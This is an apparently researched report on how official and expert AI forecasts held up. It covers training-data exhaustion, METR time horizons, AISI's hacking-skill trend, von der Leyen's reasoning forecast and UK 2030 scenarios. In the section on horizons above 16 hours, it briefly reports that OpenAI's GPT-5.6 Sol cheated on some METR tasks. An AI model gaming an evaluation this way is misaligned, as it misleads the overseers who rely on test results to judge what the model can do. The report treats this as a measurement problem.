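With the best split of compute between model size and training data, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens. A model overtrained as heavily as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs about three times as much, or 180 trillion. Both are upper estimates for public text, because some of the compute would have gone to post-training and some of the data would have been images or video. A dataset that started at Llama 3's size and grew 2 to 2.5 times a year would have reached 70 to 120 trillion tokens by September 2026. The projected growth therefore looks plausible, and a leading run of 2026 may have used a fifth to three-fifths of the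 central estimate of the stock of public text. If the stock is at the low end, near 100 trillion, a heavily overtrained model may already have used all of it.

The forecast of 2026 to 2032 is not yet due, and it may never be clearly tested. Epoch AI's September 2025 report on AI in 2030 found that language datasets had been growing 2.7 times a year, slightly faster than it had estimated in 2024. If datasets kept growing at that rate from the size of Llama 3's, they would use up the stock by mid-2027. But Epoch AI also expected the growth of human-written data to slow, because developers were moving compute to reasoning training, which needs little such data. For DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, Epoch AI cites an estimate of tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers. The model generated trillions of tokens of attempts at these problems, which DeepSeek used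 to train it.

Synthetic data is training material that AI models produce themselves. In June 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that it had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. By September 2025, according to Epoch AI, people widely believed that the newest leading models relied on it heavily. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as with software that has to pass tests. In other fields a second model can judge the answer, with less certainty.

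Synthetic text is plentiful. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, more than twice the size of Llama 3's training dataset. But training on synthetic text is expensive, because the developer has to pay for the model's attempts, the simulated environment in which it makes them and often the judging. It is also unclear how much new ability a model can gain from text that reflects what it already knows. Epoch AI said the breadth and duration of the benefits were uncertain.

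Images, audio and video are the other large reserve. Estimates of their size vary, mostly because nobody knows how to convert an hour of video into an equivalent amount of text. In August 2024 Epoch AI thought they could plausibly triple the available data, and estimated the total for 2030 at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. A year later it wrote that they might increase the stock tenfold or more. Either increase would be enough for several more years of growth if models learned as much from this material as from text, but in 2025 models were still worse at answering questions about images than at answering comparable questions in text.

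Private text is less promising. Villalobos and colleagues left instant messages out of the stock because of the legal obstacles and because the messages are divided among competing companies' platforms. Licences from publishers mainly give permission to use text, and probably add little new text, since much of what they cover is already public and therefore in the stock.

Permission has become a concern because website owners can block crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to copy pages. Blocking would reduce how much developers can use of the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated after adjusting for quality and repetition. If half the stock became unavailable, the forecast date would be only nine months to a year earlier. The effect would be larger if the owners of the best text were the most likely to block crawlers, which they probably are because they have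 the most to sell.

The British statement about the period after 2030 cannot be tested yet either, but by 2025 developers were already making the change it describes by generating high-quality data beyond what the internet offered. They apparently did so because reasoning training worked so well, not because they had run out of web pages.

An early shortage of good text probably doesn't explain why developers turned to reasoning training, or why the largest training run stopped growing for a time after early 2025. Grok-3, trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have needed about 39 trillion tokens at the best split between model size and data. That is roughly an eighth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock and well under half of its lowest, so other developers could have found enough text for a run of that size. A shortage is a more plausible explanation if text gets worse long before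 it runs out, so that the last 200 trillion tokens add much less than the first 40 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate counts a token as either usable or not, so it can't rule this out.

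## Did AI agents improve faster than official documents expected?

METR's time horizon measures the length of task that an AI system can complete. In March 2025 METR found that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and official experts repeated that rate. AI agents then improved much faster on METR's tests, and by February 2026 the best of them could complete tasks nearly four times as long as the seven-month rate implied. Figures from real research work suggest a much smaller gap.

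### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a financial trading simulator run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

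METR then paid skilled people to do the tasks and timed them. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and made over 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which is less affected by a few very slow attempts than an ordinary average. For 21 of the tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts on tasks that take a minute or more succeeded, so a 50% success rate for a machine is better than it sounds.

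Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

The agent's chance of success is p, the time the task takes a human is t, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. The bracket is zero when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon.

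The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, at the shorter length where p reaches 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the gap is fivefold, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, 20% of five-hour tasks. METR (2026) warned that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks.

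*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, notes that none of this measures how long an agent can work unattended. An agent may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

### Four doubling times from one series

METR estimates the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a line. The result depends heavily on the first year included. In January 2026, METR released a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, and published new doubling times for several periods (METR, 2026).

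| Fit | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| January 2026 update, with old values for the earliest models | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 update | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 update | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in the test's tasks. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes progress between them look faster. METR judged that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty from the original ones.

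A statistical check published in October 2026 gives another reason to distrust the steepest fits. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task equally harder for AI. It found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for models as 30-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes and GPT-4o one of about six, so the fits that start in 2023 and 2024 both include the range where horizons could grow with little improvement.

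### What the official experts wrote about agents

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out before METR's first results. In the foreword, Bengio described agents as systems that "can autonomously plan and act to achieve goals" with little or no human oversight. He noted that many companies were now investing in them but gave no rate of improvement there.

The experts first used METR's measure in October 2025, in the first Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the leading 50% time horizon had risen "from 18 minutes to over 2 hours over the past year". They wrote that a year earlier, agents could only complete small-scale tasks in limited demonstrations. They cautioned, among other things, that success rates on realistic workplace tasks remained low and that the evidence for similar trends outside software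 was less robust.

The February 2026 edition returned to the long-run rate. It said that the complexity of software tasks that agents can accomplish "doubles approximately every seven months", and attributed the estimate to researchers. It also described agents as reliable on software tasks of about half an hour. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the report, so both statements probably come from METR.

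The two later texts are hard to reconcile. Going from 18 minutes to two hours in a year takes 2.7 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. The figures the group published in October implied doubling at least that fast, yet in February it repeated the seven-month average for the period since 2019. That average was still correct as a description of the past, since METR's January update gave 196 days for the same years, but the October figures were a better guide to what agents would be able to do in a year's time.

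### Extending the seven-month trend

None of these statements is a forecast, so testing the rate means extending it from a known starting point. The natural one is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, just before METR published its trend. METR's January 2026 table gives the model a horizon of 60 minutes. The next table compares METR's later measurements with a horizon that doubles every 207 days from that point.

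| Model | Date | Horizon if the trend had held | METR's measurement | Measured ÷ trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenAI | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | 3.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Tested in March 2026 | 3.7 hours | At least 16 hours | At least 4.3 |

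METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, which *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) also rounds to 12 hours. At one doubling every 207 days, agents would not have reached that level until March 2027, about 13 months later. The gap is shorter when measured at the 3.2 hours that the trend implied for February 2026, because GPT-5 passed that level in August 2025, six months early.

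METR changed both its tasks and its calculations during this period, which complicates the comparison. The 207-day trend comes from the original 170 tasks, while the measurements come from the larger set, on which Costa found that horizons grow faster. At Costa's conversion rate, the twelvefold rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 would have been about eightfold on the original tasks, or 2.5 times what the trend implied. The lowest estimate within Costa's margin of error is sixfold, still 1.9 times what the trend implied.

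METR also corrected an error in its model in March 2026, which lowered the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The table has the corrected values for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the January values for the others. Lowering the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by the full 20% would leave them at 1.6 to 1.7 times the trend.

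The margins of error for individual models are wider than any of these corrections. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and the lower end is only slightly above the trend. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that errors tend to be correlated across models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are both at the bottom of their intervals, Opus 4.5 is 2.1 times the trend, and if both are at the top, it is 2.8 times the trend.

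On METR's tasks, AI agents clearly improved faster than the extended seven-month doubling trend implied. Their time horizon doubled about every 97 days between 60 minutes and 12 hours. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found does not explain the difference, because the comparison starts at 60 minutes, above that stretch.

A more cautious reader of METR's paper could have anticipated part of this faster progress. Kwa and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend, and that fitting only the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days. They had low confidence in this recent trend, which rested on seven models. It proved more accurate than the long-run trend but was still too slow, projecting a time horizon of 5.4 hours for February 2026. Even specialists who knew the data well underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a researcher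 who had since joined METR wrote that forecasts made on 14 January 2026 already seemed "much too conservative" a month later.

The paper's most widely repeated projection is not yet due. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, on the long-run trend, agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would have to double another 3.8 times to get there. That would take until April 2028 if the horizon doubles every 207 days, June 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days. METR would need much longer tasks to tell when agents reach that point.

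### How quickly the half-hour statement aged

The February 2026 description of agents as reliable on half-hour tasks is a measurement, and one can compare it directly with what came next. If "reliable" means an 80% success rate, the best horizon that METR had published by April was 1.5 hours. In May, after it added Claude Mythos Preview, the best was 3 hours 6 minutes. (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay of November 2026, puts the same model at about 4 hours.)

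Going from half an hour to three hours is a sixfold increase, which would have taken 18 months at a doubling every seven months. Somebody who relied on both of the report's statements would have expected agents to reach three hours around August 2027, but they reached it three months after publication.

The sixfold gap overstates how much agents improved in three months. The writing had to finish before publication, so the report's half-hour figure described models from 2025, and METR's revisions changed the scale in the meantime. METR also tests only some models. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip a release entirely, so the best published figure can stay the same for months and then jump. Still, for someone reading the report in May 2026, its most specific number about agents was out by a factor of six on the test it came from.

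### Above 16 hours

METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, so once a model completes most of the tasks, there is almost nothing left to fit the curve to. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged task set as "now nearly saturated". The human times are also least reliable for long tasks, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

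*How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post about the original test, counted only 14 tasks in the range that decided the leading models' scores, and noted that one or two more successes would lengthen a model's horizon significantly. The longer test narrowed the uncertainty, but the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times.

By June 2026 the measurement had stopped working for at least one leading model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, and METR calculated its horizon as about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The 207-day trend would have given about five hours by then, less than half the lowest figure. The trend was therefore still too low, but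 nobody can say by how much after the spring of 2026.

*The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule and leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend lines. Some analysts instead estimate horizons from general test scores. Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which puts the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that the earlier relation between test scores and horizons continues beyond the range where METR could check it.

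METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new test includes much longer tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. This supports the direction of the earlier results and weakens the idea that the fast growth was a quirk of the old tasks.

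### Benchmark tasks and real work

A more basic objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, while real work often involves other people, changing circumstances and results that only an expert can judge. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 signs of "messiness" and found that, among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. METR also warns on its tracker that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In one such comparison, software maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular coding benchmark's automatic tests, mostly over code quality and project conventions.

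These findings are more about the length of the time horizon than how fast it grows. Agents improved at about the same rate on the messier half of METR's tasks as on the tidier half. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also treats the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real, but notes that some tasks are quick for people and very hard for AI.

Training models for the kind of work in the test would affect how fast time horizons grow. The forum post argues that developers do this, since many of the tasks that decided the scores were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI has said it targets. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, has driven much of the recent progress and works best where a computer can check the answers. METR designed its tasks to be checked this way, so time horizons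 have probably grown faster than ability in general.

METR's November tests included some work that depends on judgment. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised benchmarks, welcomed the change and said the result did not surprise him.

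Companies' internal records are a more direct check on the benchmark. Naam calculates that in late 2026 agents at OpenAI completed 80% of real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, a figure he adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. He finds that the horizon estimated from test scores is 33 times as long for OpenAI, which implies a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours. METR never measured that horizon. Its highest published 80% figure, 3 hours 6 minutes, is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The gap would be wider on a like-for-like comparison, because OpenAI's agents in October were probably better than the model METR had tested in March.

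METR's own data account for a gap of about that size. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on a set of METR's internal software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR's human times come from people new to the task, whereas a company's researchers estimate how long a job would take someone who knows the project.

The statement's half-hour figure was far too low for METR's benchmark by May, but going by Naam's numbers, agents at OpenAI were still not reliable on half-hour research tasks in October.

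The evidence on the rate of improvement has changed recently. In September 2026, Naam read OpenAI's first internal figures, which covered January to July, as showing little change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update with a revised method, shows a clear rise. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at those success rates more than doubled in seven months.

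A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI's 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. This assumes that METR's curve applies and that the typical task in each group is near the middle of its range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). On the same assumptions, the 80% horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes to 16. Those lengths are much shorter than the tasks in the data, but the result agrees with Naam, who found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

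The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

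At the experts' rate of one doubling every seven months, OpenAI's horizon would have doubled between March and October. By this estimate it grew 2.6-fold, to 1.3 times the projected length, so the experts' rate was close on real research tasks. This conclusion is tentative because the figures are one company's estimates of its own agents' success, and researchers may have given the agents harder or easier work as the year went on.

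## How did officials' own forecasts turn out?

Governments borrowed most of their projections from outside researchers, but in a few cases officials looked ahead themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute fitted a growth trend to its own tests of AI models' hacking skills. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, named a year in which AI would approach human reasoning. The UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030. Only the hacking trend has clearly been tested by events, and progress was faster than it projected.

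### The British trend in hacking skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities. It had studied more than 30 systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said in the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no government body had offered more robust public evidence of how fast AI was advancing.

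AISI explained its hacking trend in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). AISI measured a time horizon like METR's, at an 80% success rate. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target system, for example by attacking a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. This figure applies only to similar tasks and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

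AISI says the set of tasks is narrow and covers only some of the abilities a real attack requires. The longest task takes a person 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. A 16-minute horizon would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, the faster rate would give a horizon more than four times as long.

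AISI's estimates rest on few models, so it checked the February figure by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, well below November's estimate of 8 months. Part of the change may come from the period chosen for the fit, since METR's doubling times also shrank when it started its fit at a later date.

Over the six months from November 2025 to May 2026, the two rates give projections that differ by a factor of only 1.4, which is too little to tell whether the forecast was close or too slow. In May, AISI reported that the next models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends". Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

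Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings. At 4.7 months each, a model would reach eight hours around September 2027, and at 8 months each, around the start of 2029. AISI estimates horizons from the whole set of tasks, so solving six long ones is not quite the same as having an eight-hour horizon. Even so, the new models were probably more than a year ahead of the faster trend. Both rates underestimated progress, but this conclusion is firm only for the 8-month rate. It is tentative for the 4.7-month rate, which only these two models have exceeded.

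AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It described its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, so the trend was at most a conditional projection. But AISI tracks the rate to help governments prepare. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said AI hacking skills were advancing much faster than the government had expected.

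By then, AISI could calculate a horizon only with the token limit, because models succeeded too often without it. The limit keeps the results comparable, but it holds back newer models more, because they gain the most from extra tokens. The measured trend therefore probably understates how fast the models improved.

AISI had some evidence from outside the narrow set. Using METR's data on software tasks, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months at 80% reliability since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. AISI also runs two simulated attacks on small company networks, in which the attacker starts with access and nobody defends the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before,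 in three of ten attempts. These results confirm that the models improved, but two simulations are too few to fit a trend, and AISI cautioned that it cannot tell from this evidence how the models would perform against defended systems.

### Human reasoning by 2026

Ursula von der Leyen made her forecast on 20 May 2025 while arguing for a more flexible EU budget. Officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90% of it in advance. At that time, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "[n]ow we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025, as reproduced by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce).

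Her case for flexibility did not depend on the date, because if officials had been wrong about AI by even ten years, that would have been reason enough to keep more money uncommitted. A confident one-year forecast also fits poorly with her argument that nobody can know what is coming.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence. The Commission answered after about three months, according to *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle big tech* (2025) in the Italian newspaper L'Indipendente. The Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people: Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

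On 10 November 2025 the council published an open letter from 73 scientists in Europe, Britain and North America, MLex reported in *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The scientists wrote that von der Leyen had relied on "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", according to the text in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that they asked her to retract the claim, examine what companies say about their products and seek impartial scientific evidence.

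The scientists had good grounds to question the evidence. Amodei, Huang and Altman run companies that gain when people expect rapid progress. They may still be right, and Amodei and Altman see models before the public does, but the Commission could have asked for data to support their statements. The letter attributes the forecast to the three executives and does not mention Bengio in that passage. The charge of marketing does not fit him, since he is an academic who often warns about the dangers of AI. But the expert report he chaired gives little support to a forecast for 2026, because it allowed for both slow and fast progress.

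The scientists also called the statement inaccurate, which was harder to show in November 2025, before the year in question had begun. It is still hard to show because von der Leyen did not name a measure. She said that AI would "approach" human reasoning, but MLex summarized this as AI reaching human-level reasoning, a much stronger claim.

OpenAI's o3 had arguably fulfilled the forecast before she made it, if coming close to people on one difficult reasoning test is enough. If AI had to reason as well as people on most kinds of problem, the evidence from 2026 suggests the forecast failed, though not conclusively. In June the UK Government Office for Science still treated AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks as one possibility for 2030, and in METR's November tests, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Because the evidence fits both a forecast that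 came true early and one that failed, the verdict is "cannot be observed".

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, claimed that machines already surpassed human intelligence, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, an essay critical of both him and von der Leyen. Like her, he gave no evidence. The essay argues that taxpayers bear the cost when officials base policy on speculation.

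### The British scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first scenarios in 2023 for the Bletchley summit. It developed them from its paper on future risks, which the government published that October. The full text of *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025.

GO-Science began with five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who can get access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. It gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. After GO-Science removed the incoherent ones, experts voted on the remaining 13 to find five that were varied and interesting, rather than the five most likely. GO-Science also left out new UK policies and any largely benign future, because it wanted departments to test their plans against difficult conditions.

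It stressed that the scenarios were not predictions, but it gave each one a short list of "key turning points in 2025". There were 15 in all, and most can now be checked. The table covers seven. Much of the evidence comes from the rewritten scenarios, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026).

| Scenario | Turning point for 2025 | What happened | Did it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Delays to well-known systems set off an "AI bust" and a brief financial crisis | Outside funding for AI companies grew by over 200% in 2025 | No |
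| Unpredictable Advanced AI | A conflict disrupts supplies from a key chipmaker | World AI computing capacity kept growing, by about 3.3 times a year on Epoch AI's estimate | No |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data centre shortages push developers towards narrow systems | Chips were scarce, but developers built general-purpose agents | Mostly not |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states' AI products sell worldwide at competitive prices | DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January 2025, and China came to lead in open-weight models | Yes |
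| AI "Wild West" | Criminals get phishing tools built on open-source models | Anthropic reported AI-assisted Chinese spying and North Korean job fraud | Misuse grew, but these cases took another form |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | An architectural breakthrough ends doubts about scaling | Reasoning models spread, which was a change in training more than in architecture | Arguable |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | An AI-driven medical breakthrough wins over the public | GO-Science still described a mixture of hopes and fears in 2026 | No sign of it |

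The match on Chinese AI is the most impressive, since GO-Science wrote the scenarios more than a year before DeepSeek's release. But readers could not have used them as a warning, because the government published them three months after the release. Other turning points, such as competition between leading developers producing more capable systems, were so general that they were almost bound to occur.

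The least optimistic scenario, "AI Disappoints", has already proved too cautious about what AI can do. In it, AI in 2030 still struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close supervision, and only organisations that have overcome practical barriers use semi-autonomous agents. In June 2026, GO-Science wrote that AI systems already worked with a high degree of autonomy and outperformed experts in some fields. It cited METR's time horizons as evidence, but warned that they do not generalise to all kinds of work.

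The other half of the scenario, in which businesses make little use of AI, is still possible. GO-Science reported that only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms did.

GO-Science rewrote this scenario as "Slow Burn" because AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". It also raised the bottom of its capability scale, so a score of 1 out of 5 now means systems substantially better than those of 2026. When "AI Wild West" became "Open Frontier", its capability score fell from 3 to 1, even though AI in the new version is more capable and writes nearly all code by 2030.

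The new scenarios diverge mainly in 2028 and 2029, so events in 2027 may do little to show which is closest to reality. In both of the slower scenarios, the market value of AI companies falls in 2028 and progress slows after that year. In "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029, and in "Take-Off" it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from the same year.

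### Which forecasts could have failed?

AISI's trend had a unit, a rate and a margin of error, so anyone could check its predictions against the next model. It failed within six months. If AISI's tasks stay this short, though, a later trend may be wrong without anyone being able to measure by how much. The institute says it is developing harder tests.

Von der Leyen's forecast had a deadline but no way to tell whether AI had met it. To make it testable, the Commission would have needed to name a set of reasoning problems and the human score AI had to match.

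Some events in the GO-Science scenarios can be checked, but no result would count against the set as a whole, because the scenarios include both a boom and a bust and GO-Science expected the real future to mix elements of several.

Forecasts that include probabilities can be graded. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better. If GO-Science had given an AI bust in 2025 a 10% chance, its score would be 0.01, and at 60% it would be 0.36. An average over all 15 turning points would have given a rough idea of how well the experts understood the field.

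In 2026, GO-Science declined to estimate likelihoods, on the grounds that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. Giving one scenario a probability of 50% might also lead officials to plan for that one alone, when a department should be ready for some unlikely disasters. But GO-Science did judge likelihoods when it decided that AI was unlikely to disappoint, and again when it set Slow Burn's adoption score at what it called the lowest plausible level. Nobody can check those judgments against outcomes, because GO-Science expressed them in words and scores instead of probabilities.

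## Did the errors run fast or slow, and why?

Projections about the inputs to AI, such as computing power and text, were close or ran fast, while those about what AI agents can do ran slow, at least on the tests that supplied the numbers. Few of the misses are independent, and one of the most important rests on a newspaper's estimate of a single training run.

### The scorecard

The table lists the projections that had come due by the end of 2026, plus an early check on the British cost projection, which runs to 2030.

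| Projection | Projected | Observed | Size of error | Verdict | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run to July 2025, Bengio's group | Growth of 4 times a year | 3.9 to 4.3 times a year | About 10% or less | Close | Tentative |
| Cost of the largest run in July 2025, British officials | $720 million | About $500 million | 1.4 times too high | Close | Tentative |
| Largest training run by the end of 2026, Bengio's group | 2.1 or 5 × 10^27 FLOP, depending on the baseline | About 10^27 FLOP | 2 to 5 times too high | Ran fast | Tentative |
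| Models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, Kumar and Manning | 34 | 33 | One model | Close | Tentative |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025, Kumar and Manning | 7 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 models too many | Ran fast | Tentative |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025, Epoch AI | About 10 | 3 or 4 | 6 or 7 models too many | Ran fast | Tentative |
| Companies above the US thresholds, BIS | 0 to 15 | About 3 above the model threshold | None | Close | Firm, but only because the range was so wide |
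| Year when good text runs out, Epoch AI's 2022 paper | 2024 | Still ahead in September 2025 | At least a year too early, probably about four | Ran fast | Firm |
| Agents' 50% time horizon in February 2026, at the experts' seven-month doubling | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | 3.8 times too low | Ran slow | Firm on METR's tasks |
| Growth of the horizon on OpenAI's research tasks, March to October 2026, at the same rate | 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.3 times too low | Close | Tentative |
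| Eight-hour hacking tasks, AISI's 8-month doubling | Start of 2029 | By May 2026 | Over two years too late | Ran slow | Firm |
| Eight-hour hacking tasks, AISI's 4.7-month doubling | September 2027 | By May 2026 | Over a year too late | Ran slow | Tentative |
| AI approaches human reasoning, von der Leyen | 2026 | No agreed measure | Unknown | Cannot be observed | – |
| Models above the thresholds at the end of 2026, both groups | 77 above 10^25; 24 to 30 above 10^26 | No public count | Unknown | Cannot be observed | – |

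Several projections are not yet due. They include the 10,000-fold increase in training compute, the $150 billion training run, the full use of public text around 2028, and the month-long tasks expected between 2028 and 2031 on METR's trend. Epoch AI also projected 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528.

In 2023 British officials also forecast that investment would keep growing rapidly and that AI progress would continue. They were right on both, but they gave no figures, so nobody can say how close they came. In June 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024,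 compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

### Is there a systematic direction?

Of the seven rows that are misses, four ran fast and three ran slow. That is the most even split possible, so the record does not support a general claim that officials overestimate or underestimate AI.

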